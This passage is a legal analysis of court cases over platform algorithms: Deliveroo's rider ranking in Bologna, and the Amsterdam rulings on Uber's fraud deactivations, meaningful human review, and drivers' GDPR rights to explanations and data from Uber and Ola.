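During the case, Deliveroo announced that on 2 November 2020, 25 days before the final hearing, it had stopped using scores to set booking times. It asked the judge to close the case, arguing that there was nothing left to decide. She refused because the company had not admitted that the system was discriminatory and the unions still wanted a declaration and damages. *L'algoritmo Franck, cieco ma non troppo* (Fassina, 2021), written by the head of CGIL's national legal office, describes the change as a last-minute move.

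The withdrawal limited what the court could order. The unions had asked for changes to the ranking and a plan to remove the discrimination. The judge held that she could not order Deliveroo to end conduct that had already ended, so the order does not require the company to change its practices. She told Deliveroo to publish the ruling on its website and in the platform's "frequently asked questions", and to pay for an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*. She did not order it to disclose the formula.

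Deliveroo also had to pay the unions €50,000 in damages, plus interest and €7,254 in legal fees. The damages were for harm to the unions' own ability to represent workers, and individual riders received none of the money. The judge set the amount by considering how widely, systematically and openly Deliveroo had used the system, and she cited EU case law that requires sanctions to be a deterrent. Fassina calls the award punitive damages.

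Deliveroo said the judgment concerned a "historic optional booking model" that it no longer used in Italy or elsewhere, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*. Fava (2021), in *L'ordinanza del Tribunale di Bologna in merito alla possibile discriminatorietà dell'algoritmo*, agrees that the practical effect was small. He adds that a newer collective agreement between the platforms' association and another union, UGL, already contained rules on ranking and discrimination. Barbera is less reassured, because nobody outside Deliveroo knew how the replacement algorithm worked.

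### The lack of statistics on harm

Fava's main objection is that the judge condemned a harm that was only potential. The judge did not identify any rider who had lost work because of a strike, and the unions presented no figures comparing strikers' scores with those of other riders. The only measured drop reported in the order, from 86% to 81%, followed late cancellations, and Prisco did not say he had cancelled in order to strike. The judge noted that she was deciding in a summary procedure, which involves a more limited examination of the evidence.

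The law does not require such figures, however. Claimants can rely on statistics or other facts, and the Italian definition of indirect discrimination covers rules that "may" put a protected group at a disadvantage. The judge also drew on an appeal ruling against the airline Ryanair, recounted in Corte di Cassazione (2021). Ryanair's terms for cabin crew withdrew pay rises and roster changes if the crew took industrial action. When a CGIL union sued, Ryanair objected that the union had no evidence of discrimination, not even statistics. The appeal court in Brescia held that the potential for harm was enough, even without an identifiable victim, and upheld damages of €50,000. *Compensatory Damages In Case Of Limitation Of The Workers Freedom Of Association* (De Luca and Cannone, 2021) reports that the Corte di Cassazione confirmed the decision in July 2021.

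The Ryanair precedent does not fully answer Fava, because Ryanair's clause mentioned strikes and the Brescia court treated it as direct discrimination. In Bologna, the unions had to show that a formula that did not mention strikes would still disadvantage strikers. They showed that a striker who kept a booking would lose reliability, but not how often this would push someone into a later booking time. Deliveroo had the scores of every rider in Italy and could have tested this, but it gave the court no such analysis.

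## Uber's driver deactivations and the test for real human review (2021–2023)

Uber said that its staff decided whether to close a driver's account for fraud, and that its software only flagged accounts for them to check. If that was true, the drivers had no claim under Article 22 GDPR. The Bologna judge did not have to address the question of human review, but courts in Amsterdam did, in three rulings. In February 2021 the District Court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers. About two weeks later it rejected a similar claim by four others, and in April 2023 the Court of Appeal ruled for three of those four.

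Most of the drivers worked in Britain. They sued in Amsterdam because the Uber company that handles their data is based there, and the GDPR applies to companies established in the EU, wherever the people whose data they use live. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data, supported both lawsuits.

### Six drivers reinstated by default

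Uber did not appear in the first case, so the District Court gave judgment on 24 February 2021 without hearing the company's side. The claimants were five drivers from the UK and one from the Netherlands. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), the court concluded that the deactivations could be regarded as solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and should be annulled. The court gave Uber a week to reopen the accounts and ordered it to pay €3,536.89 in costs. The blog post gives the date of the ruling as 14 April, which is around when it became widely known.

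ADCU's *Dutch & UK courts order Uber to reinstate 'robo-fired' drivers* called this the first time a court had ordered the overturning of an automated decision to dismiss workers. But the ruling was a default judgment, which is weak authority. If a properly summoned defendant in a Dutch civil case stays away, the judge grants the claim unless it appears unlawful or unfounded, without testing the claimant's facts against other evidence. Nobody told the court whether an Uber employee had looked at the six files, so the ruling offers no guidance on what such a review should involve. The ruling is of interest for its remedy, because Article 22 does not specify what happens to a decision that breaches it, and here the court undid the deactivations.

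In *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021), an Uber spokesperson told ITV News that the company had not known about the case and that the judgment was "automatic and not considered". Anton Ekker, the drivers' lawyer, replied that bailiffs had served both the summons and the judgment at Uber's Amsterdam headquarters, and that he had warned the company before he sued. Uber said it would contest the ruling. Dutch law allows an absent defendant to file an objection that reopens the case before the same court, so the February order on the six accounts was not necessarily final.

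Transport for London, which licenses the city's private-hire drivers, had also revoked the licence of one of the drivers, who therefore could not work for Uber's competitors either. Uber routinely informed the regulator when it dismissed someone for fraud. A London magistrates' court ordered the regulator to restore the licence in the same week that the union announced the Amsterdam judgment.

### The District Court accepts Uber's account

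Uber defended itself in the second lawsuit, unlike in the first. The case concerned four drivers from London, Birmingham and Lisbon whom Uber had accused of fraud. They denied it, and ITPro's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over 'robo-firing' algorithm* reports that nobody had taken the allegations to the police.

Uber agreed that it used software to detect possible fraud but denied that the software closed accounts. Uber said that when the software flagged possible fraud, a specialised team investigated, following internal protocols and drawing on its own knowledge and experience. The team could confirm or reject the suspicion, and two members had to agree before Uber deactivated the account. On the basis of this explanation, the District Court held on 11 March 2021 that there had been meaningful human intervention, according to a summary by the Dutch law firm De Clercq. Article 22 therefore did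 not apply.

The court had not inspected the team's files or questioned its members. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), two legal scholars at Radboud University, point out that it accepted Uber's description because the drivers had not contested it. The drivers could hardly have contested it in detail, because only Uber knew what had happened between the fraud signal and the message it sent them.

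Uber described a rule that two people must agree, but the rule also doesn't show what they examined. If both reviewers habitually accept the software's finding, the second review adds no further check.

The court ordered Uber to hand over data it had used in deactivating two of the drivers, but it awarded no damages and expected the drivers to make more specific requests for other personal data. Their supporters told Vice that aspects of that day's judgments "unduly put the burden of proof" on workers, and said they might appeal. Uber told ITV News that the court had "found comprehensively in Uber's favour", although the court had ordered it to disclose data.

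### What the appeal court knew about the four deactivations

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the deactivations on 4 April 2023. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the facts and numbers the four drivers 1 to 4. Uber had told each of them that it was closing their account because of fraud and that the decision was final. It told only driver 3 what they had supposedly done.

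Uber's detection software, ERAF, applied dozens of rules to look for many kinds of fraud. Two members of the operational risk team then confirmed or ruled out fraud, and their protocols required them to consider facts beyond those the software had supplied before deciding. The team worked in Krakow, Poland, according to *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment by WageIndicator, which collects information on pay and labour law.

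In its privacy notice at the time, Uber told users, including drivers, that it used automated decision-making for purposes such as deactivating people who had engaged in fraud. This was hard to reconcile with its account in court that staff made these decisions. The notice does not show how Uber handled any particular driver's file, but it made the drivers' version easier to believe.

The court readily found that the other conditions of Article 22 were met. Losing their accounts affected the drivers considerably, it held, and the end of their contracts with Uber was a legal effect. It also found that the software had profiled them, which Uber did not dispute, or not sufficiently. The outcome therefore depended on what the two employees had contributed to the decisions.

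The drivers' right to an explanation also depended on Article 22, because the Court of Appeal read Article 15(1)(h) as covering only decisions that fall under that article.

Metikoš (2023) disputes this reading in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the appeal rulings published in a Dutch privacy law journal. The phrase "at least in those cases" can also be read as leaving room for explanations of partly automated decisions, and the Austrian data protection authority granted a request for one in 2020. Metikoš concedes that the provision is so unclear that the court's choice is understandable. But the court's reading leaves out the many cases in which a person makes the final decision with crucial help from an algorithm. It also gives companies more to gain from claiming human involvement, since if the claim succeeds, neither the prohibition nor the duty to explain applies.

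### The criteria for meaningful involvement

The GDPR does not define meaningful human involvement. In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that a reviewer must have the authority, competence and information to change the outcome.

These criteria describe a good reviewer, but a court also needs evidence that the reviewer carried out the review. The Court of Appeal looked for signs that Uber's staff had affected the outcome, and found few for drivers 1, 2 and 4. The table lists the criteria and these signs alongside what Uber could show.

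| Criterion or sign | What Uber showed for drivers 1, 2 and 4 |
|---|---|
| Authority to change the outcome | Two employees had to take the final step |
| Competence | Their qualifications and level of knowledge remained unclear |
| Use of all relevant information | Protocols told staff to look beyond the software's findings |
| Influence on the result | No examples or figures |
| Contact with the driver | No evidence that anyone had heard the driver |

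The court concluded that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than symbolic. It remarked that the reviewers' qualifications were unclear and that the drivers had not been heard, as quoted in *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, a report in the British taxi trade publication TaxiPoint.

The lack of contact mattered because ride data may not explain a driver's behaviour. Suppose software flags a driver who collected ten cancellation fees in one evening. The driver may have accepted rides without intending to complete them, or may have waited outside a stadium for passengers who found another way home. A reviewer in Krakow who sees only the ten cancellations has much the same information as the software. A conversation with the driver could supply the missing facts and would leave evidence that a person had considered them.

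BDK Advokati infers from the judgment a general rule that companies must give people a real opportunity to state their views before reaching an automated decision about them. This goes further than the wording of the GDPR, because the Article 22 right to express a point of view does not expressly require a hearing beforehand. The appeal court treated the lack of a conversation with the drivers as evidence about the quality of the review. A company could presumably prove in other ways that its staff had investigated properly, such as with notes showing what they checked and why they rejected an innocent explanation.

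Figures on how often staff overrule the software would also help, though they can be ambiguous. Uber gave the court none, so the following numbers are invented. If reviewers cleared 300 of 1,000 flagged drivers, they would clearly be doing more than approving the software's output. If they cleared only five, the software might be very accurate or the reviewers might trust it too much. A company could test these explanations by asking other reviewers to judge a sample of the same files without knowing what the software had concluded.

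### How the rules of proof decided the case

A claimant in a Dutch civil case normally has to prove the facts on which the claim rests. But a judge must treat a fact as established if the other side does not dispute it, or disputes it without enough detail. How much detail is enough depends partly on who has the information.

The drivers had made a reasoned case that nobody had meaningfully reviewed their accounts. Uber pointed to the two employees, the protocols and the duty to look at other facts, but did not explain how the employees had influenced the decisions on drivers 1, 2 and 4. The Court of Appeal did not require the drivers to prove what had happened inside Uber. It found Uber's answer insufficient and therefore held that the three decisions were based solely on automated processing.

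The same rule largely accounts for all three rulings. In February 2021 Uber contested nothing, so the court accepted the drivers' version. In March the drivers did not challenge Uber's description of its risk team, and the court accepted it. On appeal the drivers challenged that description, and Uber could not support it with details about the individual cases. The results differed mainly because of what each side put before the judges, so it is risky to treat any of them as a general verdict on Uber's fraud reviews.

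The appeal court found that Uber had not shown its reviews to be much more than a symbolic act. Summaries of the ruling often overstate this finding. Eurofound's record and the ADCU, for example, both say the court found that the reviews were only symbolic. Under the court's actual finding, Uber may have employed diligent reviewers and defended them badly. Uber or another platform could win under the same test with better records.

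The emphasis on proof still helps workers, because the legal definition does not settle how they can show that a decision lacked real human involvement. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a paper on people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations, argues that the required level of human involvement is unclear and that it is almost impossible to prove from outside that a human actually made a decision. Under the appeal court's approach, the worker needs a plausible case, and the company that keeps the records must then answer it in detail. The Bologna judge expected much the same of Deliveroo, although she could also rely on a special rule of proof in discrimination law.

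A weakness of this approach is that paperwork can make a review look more thorough than it was. A reviewer may write three sentences in every file and still follow the software every time. To detect this, a judge would need to compare the notes with the outcomes, and a driver would need enough access to the records to point out the pattern. This problem did not arise in Uber's appeal, because the company offered so little to examine.

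### Why driver 3 lost

Uber told the court that someone had interviewed driver 3 before it deactivated the account, and the driver did not dispute this. The court held that the interview made it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened. It therefore did not treat the decision as solely automated, and it found that driver 3 had not shown that Uber wrongly refused the request for information.

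This follows from the same approach to proof. Uber had a concrete, undisputed fact about Driver 3, but only a general procedure for the other three. Driver 3 would then have needed to give reasons to think the interview was a formality, for example that the interviewer had no power to keep the account open.

But an interview alone is not enough to prove meaningful involvement under the definition. It shows that an employee spoke to the driver, and perhaps learned information the software lacked, but not that the employee could change the outcome or was competent to judge the evidence. If courts accept any conversation as sufficient, a platform could add a scripted call to its procedure and continue to follow the software's recommendation. The judgment on driver 3 stops short of accepting any conversation as sufficient, because nobody had argued that the interview was a mere formality.

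Uber had treated driver 3 more fairly than the others by describing the alleged conduct and holding an interview. Yet after the appeal, only the other three were entitled to learn how the software had assessed them. Metikoš's broader reading of the right to an explanation would remove this difference, since a driver could ask about the software's part in a decision even if a person had made the final choice.

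### What Uber had to hand over

The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to give drivers 1, 2 and 4 access to personal data and information about the automated decisions. This information had to cover everything listed in Article 15(1)(h), including the logic involved, and be complete enough for the drivers to understand why Uber had dismissed them. The court rejected Uber's attempt to withhold all of it as a trade secret. Uber would owe €4,000 for each day it failed to comply.

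The drivers had not asked the appeal court to ban Uber from deactivating accounts automatically, and it did not. BDK Advokati reports that the court found an infringement of Article 22, but the practical result was an order under Article 15. Article 22 mainly established that the drivers were entitled to an explanation, which they could use to challenge the deactivations later. Unlike the default judgment for the other six drivers, the ruling did not restore their accounts.

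The court also did not decide whether the drivers had committed fraud. An accusation can be true or false whether or not a human reviewed it. Drivers who wanted to clear their names would still have to find out what they were accused of and then contest it.

### The penalty payments

Six months later, the two sides returned to the District Court over whether Uber had complied. On 5 October 2023, in proceedings for urgent relief, Judge R.A. Dudok van Heel found that Uber had failed to obey the order in the case of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. By then Uber owed €584,000, made up of 146 daily penalties of €4,000, and the total would keep growing each day.

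This was a penalty payment, which a Dutch court uses to pressure a party that disobeys an order. The money goes to the claimants, so Uber owed it to the drivers rather than the state. Some headlines, such as Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023), incorrectly called it a fine.

Uber had sent these two drivers more information about the review by its staff, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. But the Court of Appeal had already held that the decisions were solely automated despite this review. The drivers were entitled to know how the software had profiled them and which factors had triggered the fraud flag, and Uber had given them none of this information. Uber argued again that its dismissals were not automated, but the judge refused to reconsider the point.

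She reached a different conclusion on another driver. This was presumably one of the three who had won in April, since the appeal court had rejected driver 3's request and left no order for that driver to enforce. TechCrunch describes Uber's explanation in *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023). An automated rule had considered three things:

- the number of cancelled rides for which the driver received a cancellation fee
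- the number of rides the driver completed
- the ratio of cancelled to completed rides in a given period

The rule flagged possible fraud because the driver had collected a disproportionate number of cancellation fees in a short time. The driver asked what ratio Uber considered fraudulent. Uber answered that publishing the limit would make it "childishly easy" to cheat just below it. The judge agreed and found the explanation clear and, for the time being, sufficient.

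The driver therefore knows what kind of behaviour caused the flag, but not how far the figures exceeded the limit. The driver can argue that the cancellations had innocent causes, but not that Uber misapplied its own threshold. The two drivers for whom Uber had failed to comply did not even know what kind of behaviour the software had measured.

Uber asked the judge to suspend or cap the penalties, and she refused. She wrote that the failure to comply was serious and that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to avoid giving insight into its business and revenue model. She did not consider the high, uncapped penalties disproportionate, because they could give Uber enough incentive to comply. However, they had not been enough to make Uber comply in the preceding months. At €4,000 a day, continued refusal would cost about €1.46 million a year, which a company of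 Uber's size could afford to keep paying.

In response, an Uber spokesperson told TechCrunch that specially trained teams had reviewed the flagged accounts and that the court had confirmed this. Uber staff may well have handled the files, but the Court of Appeal had required more than that. Ekker called it "highly objectionable" that Uber had still not complied with the April order. Neither side appears to have announced a settlement or an appeal against the October ruling since then.

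Criticism of Uber's deactivations continued outside the courts. In findings published on 21 May 2025, the Dutch National Contact Point, which handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, concluded that Uber's deactivation practices did not meet the guidelines' requirements on transparency, non-discrimination and effective ways to complain, according to the OECD record of the case. The parties had failed to agree on terms for mediation, and the contact point cannot enforce its conclusions. The Dutch data protection authority, which does have enforcement powers, fined Uber nearly €825 million in August 2026 over automated decisions about drivers, according to *Automated decisions* by the French regulator CNIL.

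## Pay, matching and scoring at Uber and Ola: what had to be explained and disclosed (2021–2023)

Most decisions a ride-hailing app makes about drivers are less drastic than closing an account, such as which ride to offer, how much it pays and how a driver compares with others. Two more Amsterdam cases dealt with these everyday decisions, one against Uber and the other against Ola, an Indian-owned competitor that also handled its drivers' data from the Netherlands. The District Court ruled on both on 11 March 2021 and the Court of Appeal on 4 April 2023, the same days they ruled on the four deactivated drivers. The District Court required an explanation of only the system that deducted money from Ola drivers' earnings, but the Court of Appeal required explanations of nearly every system that affected drivers' income or access to work.

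The Ola case began when two drivers requested their personal data in June 2020 and a third did so in August. Ola sent some digital files and copies of documents, which the drivers considered incomplete, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of 'Ride Hailing apps' and their drivers* (2021). James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, who had won *Uber v Aslam* in the UK Supreme Court in February 2021, led the litigation. Drivers needed the app's records of their logged-on hours to calculate the minimum wage they were owed under that ruling. They also wanted the data for collective bargaining and to show how closely the software controlled them, which could help prove that they were employees.

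Ola argued that using data protection law for these purposes was an abuse of it. The District Court disagreed, holding that people do not have to give a reason when they ask for their data and that a company alleging abuse has to prove it. The court accepted the drivers' stated aim of checking whether their data was accurate and lawfully used as sufficient, even if they also hoped to find evidence for another lawsuit.

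### What the courts decided about each system

*Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Hiessl, 2022) compares the two courts' rulings system by system. The journal issue is dated 2022, but the article covers the April 2023 judgments. The table shows the results.

| System | What it does | District Court, 2021 | Court of Appeal, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching (Uber and Ola) | Pairs passengers with drivers | No explanation | Explanation |
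| Upfront pricing (Uber) | Sets the fare, and so the driver's pay, before the ride | No explanation | Explanation |
| Ratings (Uber and Ola) | Collects and averages passengers' scores | Anonymised ratings | Anonymised ratings, and an explanation of how Uber calculates the average |
| Fraud probability score (Ola) | Predicts whether a driver will cheat | Data used, no explanation | Explanation |
| Earnings profile (Ola) | Sorts drivers into segments | Data used and the driver's segment, no explanation | Explanation |
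| Deductions and penalties (Ola) | Rejects rides as invalid and withholds money | Data used and an explanation | Explanation |
| Guardian (Ola) | Alerts staff to possible safety problems | Data used, no explanation | No explanation |

The District Court held that the drivers had not adequately explained why the effects of "batched matching", Uber's system for assigning rides, were legal or similarly significant. It also refused to order an explanation of Ola's matching, and considered the information in Ola's document "How we process your data" sufficient.

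Ola's fraud probability score uses a driver's personal data to predict reliability and behaviour. The District Court classified this as profiling, so Ola had to disclose the data behind the score. The court did not consider the score an Article 22 decision, however, and did not require Ola to explain the logic behind it. The Court of Appeal looked at what could happen to drivers suspected of fraud. Ola sometimes stopped offering them rides without telling them, which Hiessl compares to Uber's deactivations. These drivers can still open the app and may wait a long time before realising that no work is coming.

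Sources differ on what Ola's earnings profile is for. Hiessl links it to bonuses, while UK Human Rights Blog reports that it influences how work is allocated. The District Court held that the profile counted as profiling because it evaluated drivers' professional performance. Ola therefore had to tell drivers which segments it had placed them in, so that they could check whether the placement was correct.

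Ola's deduction system classified certain rides as invalid and imposed a penalty or withheld part of the driver's earnings. According to Ola's own description, nobody reviewed these decisions first. The District Court found that Article 22 of the GDPR applied to them. In *The Ola & Uber judgments*, Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) write that, to their knowledge, no European court had previously ordered a company to explain the logic of such a decision under the GDPR. They and many other scholars had expected Article 22 to have little practical effect.

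Guardian generates an alert when it detects an irregularity that may mean a ride is unsafe, and an employee then phones to check. Both courts held that Article 22 did not cover Guardian. The alert alone has no effect on the driver, and Hiessl suggests that the phone call makes the case similar to one with meaningful human involvement.

Both sides claimed success in 2021. The drivers' union ADCU called the rulings a historic victory in *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola* and encouraged other workers to join a group request for their data. Uber told the *Financial Times* that the court had confirmed its dispatch system "does not equate to automated decision-making". Uber's account of the 2021 judgment was more accurate, since the only significant disclosure the court ordered in the Uber access case concerned ratings. On appeal, however, Uber also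 lost on the dispatch system.

### When the effect on a driver is significant

The courts disagreed mainly about the significance threshold, although they relied on the same EU guidelines. Under those guidelines, a decision may be significant if it can considerably affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, has lasting effects, or, in extreme cases, leads to exclusion or discrimination.

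The District Court also considered the examples in recital 71 of the GDPR, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application or a job application, which seem far more serious than a single ride offer. The court accepted that Ola's systems had some influence on drivers' behaviour, but found that the drivers had not shown a large enough effect. It reached the same conclusion about pricing, bonuses and even temporarily blocking an account on suspicion of fraud.

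The deductions were different because they affected rights the drivers already had under their agreement with Ola. A driver who has completed a ride can claim payment for it, but usually has no contractual right to the next offer. This legal distinction is clear, but it does not match the amounts of money at stake. If a driver completes 60 rides a week at €12 each, a €6 penalty imposed by the software once a month costs the driver €6 a month. A pricing change that lowers every payment by 5% costs €36 a week, or about €156 a month. Under the District Court's approach, the driver would be entitled to an explanation of the penalty but not of the pricing change.

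The Court of Appeal held that matching, pricing, bonuses and temporary blocks were all significant, because they largely determine whether a person can make a living as a platform driver. Some of the claimants were examples of this, as the platforms had suspended them, removed them or stopped offering them rides. The court also found that every part of the software that determined income met the threshold for significance.

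The Court of Appeal's reading fits the guidelines' reference to lasting effects better than the District Court's does. Matching happens repeatedly throughout the day, and a driver who receives slightly worse offers each time may never face a single decision comparable to a refused loan. But under the Court of Appeal's approach, the threshold excludes little in platform work, where almost every automated step affects someone's income. Hiessl takes the courts' opposite conclusions as evidence that the guidelines have not settled the matter. A court in another member state could still follow the District Court's reasoning.

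Drivers also had to show that a system had affected them personally. The claimants in the Uber access case asked how Uber's deactivation software worked, but both courts refused because Uber had not used it against them and they could only refer to colleagues' experiences. On the same day, the Court of Appeal granted that information to three drivers who had lost their accounts. Drivers therefore cannot rely on the access case to find out in advance what might trigger a deactivation.

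Under the Court of Appeal's narrow reading of Article 15(1)(h), which Metikoš criticised, Hiessl points out that a company answering an access request does not even have to mention a system it considers outside Article 22. If the company has classified the system wrongly, the driver may never learn enough to challenge the classification. The District Court may have read the provision more broadly, as requiring companies to disclose that they use automated decision-making or profiling even when they do not have to explain it, but Hiessl finds its judgment unclear on this.

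### What an explanation must contain

For the deductions, the District Court told Ola to disclose "the main assessment criteria and their role in the automated decision". Gellert and colleagues report that drivers had to be able to understand the criteria and check whether Ola had used their data correctly and lawfully.

The Court of Appeal set a more detailed standard, taken largely from the EU guidelines. The company must name the factors it considered and their weights "on an aggregate level". The information must be complete enough for the driver to understand the reasons for the decision and decide whether to contest it. The company does not have to provide technical details of the algorithm. The court found support for this in an EU Court of Justice ruling on airline passenger data, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), and in an adviser's opinion in the SCHUFA case on credit scores, which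 the EU court had not yet decided.

A list of factors without their weights fails the court's test because it gives a decisive factor and a trivial one the same prominence. Suppose Ola's software rejects a ride and withholds the €14 fare. When the driver asks why, Ola replies that the software uses the recorded route, the duration of the ride and the driver's history. Even if this is true, the driver still doesn't know whether the problem was a detour, a traffic jam or a complaint from last year.

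Suppose Ola adds that the software gives up to 60 points for the route, 30 for the duration and 10 for the driver's history, and rejects any ride that scores below 60 in total. This ride received 15, 25 and 10, for a total of 50. Full marks for duration would have raised the total only to 55, so the driver would gain nothing by arguing about traffic. The route score was 45 points below the maximum. If the driver's phone lost its signal in a tunnel, the driver can point this out and ask Ola to check whether the passenger paid.

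This account passes the test although it contains no source code and no description of how the software converts location signals into points. It may even contain more than the court required. Aggregate weights describe how the system works in general, so Ola could perhaps comply without giving the points for this ride. The driver would then have to compare the weights with the personal data about the ride, which Ola must disclose separately under the right of access.

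Legal scholars had disagreed for years about whether Article 15 covers only how a system works in general or also the reasons for an individual decision. Sandra Wachter and two co-authors argued for the narrower view in 2017 and concluded that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation. The opposing argument is that the right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know the grounds for it. Metikoš thinks the Court of Appeal adopted the broader view, because it required enough information to understand the reasons for the decision. That seems right, though the phrase "on an aggregate level" gives companies some room to argue for a more general account.

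The standard is easiest to apply to a system that assigns fixed points, as in the example. Gellert and colleagues note that conclusions are much harder to explain when an AI system reaches them by analysing large amounts of data. In such a system, the importance of one factor may depend on others. For instance, cancellations might count heavily against new drivers and hardly at all against experienced ones, so their average weight across all drivers would mislead both groups. The Court of Appeal required that the information help the driver contest the decision, which suggests that an average would not be enough, but the court did not have to decide this.

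### Trade secrets and fraud prevention

Uber and Ola argued that explanations would expose their trade secrets. The District Court accepted in general terms that intellectual property could justify withholding some details of an algorithm. It did not examine the argument closely, because it had already rejected nearly all the requests for explanations on other grounds.

The companies relied on the GDPR's rule that a copy of personal data must not harm the rights of others. The Court of Appeal pointed out that this rule limits only the copy and does not release a company from explaining an automated decision.

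Article 23 separately lets EU or national law restrict GDPR rights when necessary and proportionate, including to protect other people's rights and freedoms. Dutch law contains such a restriction, so trade secrets could still limit disclosure. But recital 63 states that such interests should not lead a company to refuse all information, and the court found complete refusal neither necessary nor proportionate. Metikoš explains that Uber and Ola could adequately protect their secrets by disclosing only part of the information.

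According to Hiessl, the court set an unconditional minimum under which a company must disclose the factors, their weights and what a driver needs to contest the result, but may withhold further detail. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that, under the ruling, trade secrets cannot justify withholding information relevant to explaining a decision. This is accurate if "relevant" refers to that minimum, but the ruling does not require a platform to publish everything that might help explain its software.

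Fraud prevention is a stronger reason for secrecy, because a driver who knows exactly what the software looks for may be able to avoid detection. Transport for London, for example, also requires platforms to maintain effective fraud prevention as a condition of their licences. Both courts recognised this interest. The District Court's order posed little risk to Uber, which had to reveal only some personal data about deactivated drivers. The Court of Appeal ordered explanations that came much closer to revealing the detection methods, but it still applied the same minimum standard.

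The October 2023 decision on penalty payments let Uber keep its cancellation threshold secret for the time being. In the invented example about the €14 fare, Ola could likewise withhold the 60-point limit if it had evidence that drivers would exploit it, but the driver would still see that the route record was the main problem.

### Ratings, broad requests and usable files

The courts agreed that drivers were entitled to more than their average star rating, including the full wording of passengers' comments. They also agreed that Uber and Ola had to prevent drivers from linking comments to individual passengers, so the companies were allowed to conceal which ride a comment referred to, including its start and end points.

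This gives drivers some idea of what passengers dislike, but makes an unfair comment hard to rebut. Suppose a passenger gives one star and writes "refused to help with luggage". The driver might remember declining to load a sofa, but can't show that the comment is about that incident without knowing which ride it came from. Hiessl warns that passengers' privacy could become a larger obstacle when Uber has to explain deactivations. In complaints that drivers made in France, Uber's messages gave customer complaints as the main example of a reason for closing an account.

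Both groups of drivers had also asked for all the personal data the companies held about them. The District Court considered this too general. Recital 63 allows an organisation that holds a lot of data about someone to ask which information or activities the request concerns. The court also refused several narrower requests. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021* summary of the Uber ruling, these included driver profiles, tags, guidance notes, driving behaviour data and reports based on passengers' feedback. The court rejected them as too imprecise or as a threat to passengers' privacy. In the Ola case, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021* summary of that ruling, drivers had not made clear that they could not already see their booking history, customer transactions and GPS data in the app.

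The Court of Appeal said the District Court had misinterpreted recital 63. Both companies had sent incomplete files without asking the drivers to be more specific. The drivers still lost their claim for all their data, because they had gone to court without first telling the companies what was missing and giving them a chance to supply it. A driver in a similar position would therefore be wise to send a second letter before suing.

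The court did not say how specific a driver's request must be if the company asks for more detail. This matters because drivers cannot name data that the company never told them it holds. Articles 13 and 14 are meant to solve this problem by requiring companies to give information in advance, but that information helps little if it is incomplete. Hiessl asks whether a company should be able to demand a narrower request because it has collected an enormous amount of data about someone.

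The drivers and Ola also disagreed about the format of the data. Article 20 GDPR, the right to data portability, entitles people to receive the data they have provided, in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable" form, and to pass it on to another company. The drivers wanted a CSV file, which any spreadsheet program can open, or a direct connection between computer systems. Ola objected that the right is meant to help customers switch providers. The District Court agreed that this was an important purpose, but found nothing in the GDPR to prevent drivers from using the right to analyse their own data. But it held that they could not insist on a particular format.

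On appeal, the drivers won a clearer minimum standard for the format of their data. According to WageIndicator, the Court of Appeal held that a PDF is not a structured, machine-readable format. The court made the same finding in the Uber case. A company can still choose between suitable formats, but a driver with 3,000 rides no longer has to copy times and fares from hundreds of pages to calculate an hourly wage.

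The right to data portability covers only data the driver has provided. EU guidelines interpret this as including data recorded by a device, such as a phone's location, but not the company's own conclusions. A driver who wants to see a fraud probability score must therefore rely on the right of access, which does not require the company to provide a machine-readable file.

Uber had one month to comply with the appeal ruling or face a penalty, according to WageIndicator. The Court of Appeal made its orders enforceable immediately, so an appeal to the Dutch Supreme Court would not have suspended them.

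### The exceptions no court had examined

The Court of Appeal interpreted Article 22 broadly. If every match and every fare is a solely automated decision with significant effects, Uber and Ola need an exception to Article 22 for the core of their business, a problem the District Court largely avoided.

Hiessl found that no court or regulator had yet analysed in detail what these exceptions require in algorithmic management. On Ola's deductions, the District Court noted only that Ola had not claimed an exception and that none was evident from the file. The Court of Appeal did not discuss the exceptions. It held that the drivers were entitled to the information they had asked for, whether or not the automated decisions were lawful.

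The companies would probably rely on the exception for decisions necessary to perform a contract. WageIndicator's summary of the Ola appeal quotes a privacy policy with similar wording, which allows automated decision-making only where it is necessary for the company's services or a contract. The argument is plausible for matching, since passengers expect a car within minutes and no dispatcher could compare thousands of possible pairs in that time. It is weaker for penalties, because an employee could review them before the company takes the money. Pricing is harder to classify, because a platform needs a quick way to calculate fares but could use a published tariff per kilometre instead of a complex model.

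Even under the contract exception, drivers would keep the right to human intervention, but Hiessl finds it hard to imagine meaningful intervention in matching or pricing. In a hypothetical case where 2,000 drivers each received 40 offers a day, the software would make 80,000 matches. Reviewing each for one minute would take about 1,333 hours, or a full day's work for 167 employees.

The GDPR may not require this. It gives drivers a right to obtain human intervention, which suggests a review on request after the decision, not a check of every decision in advance. If drivers contested one match in 200, the 400 reviews would take less than seven hours at the same speed. But one minute is hardly enough for a meaningful review, and by the time of the review another driver would have completed the ride. The reviewer could pay compensation or correct an error in the driver's data, but could not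 restore the lost offer. Looking for a pattern in a driver's offers over several months might be more useful, but neither court had to consider whether this would satisfy Article 22.

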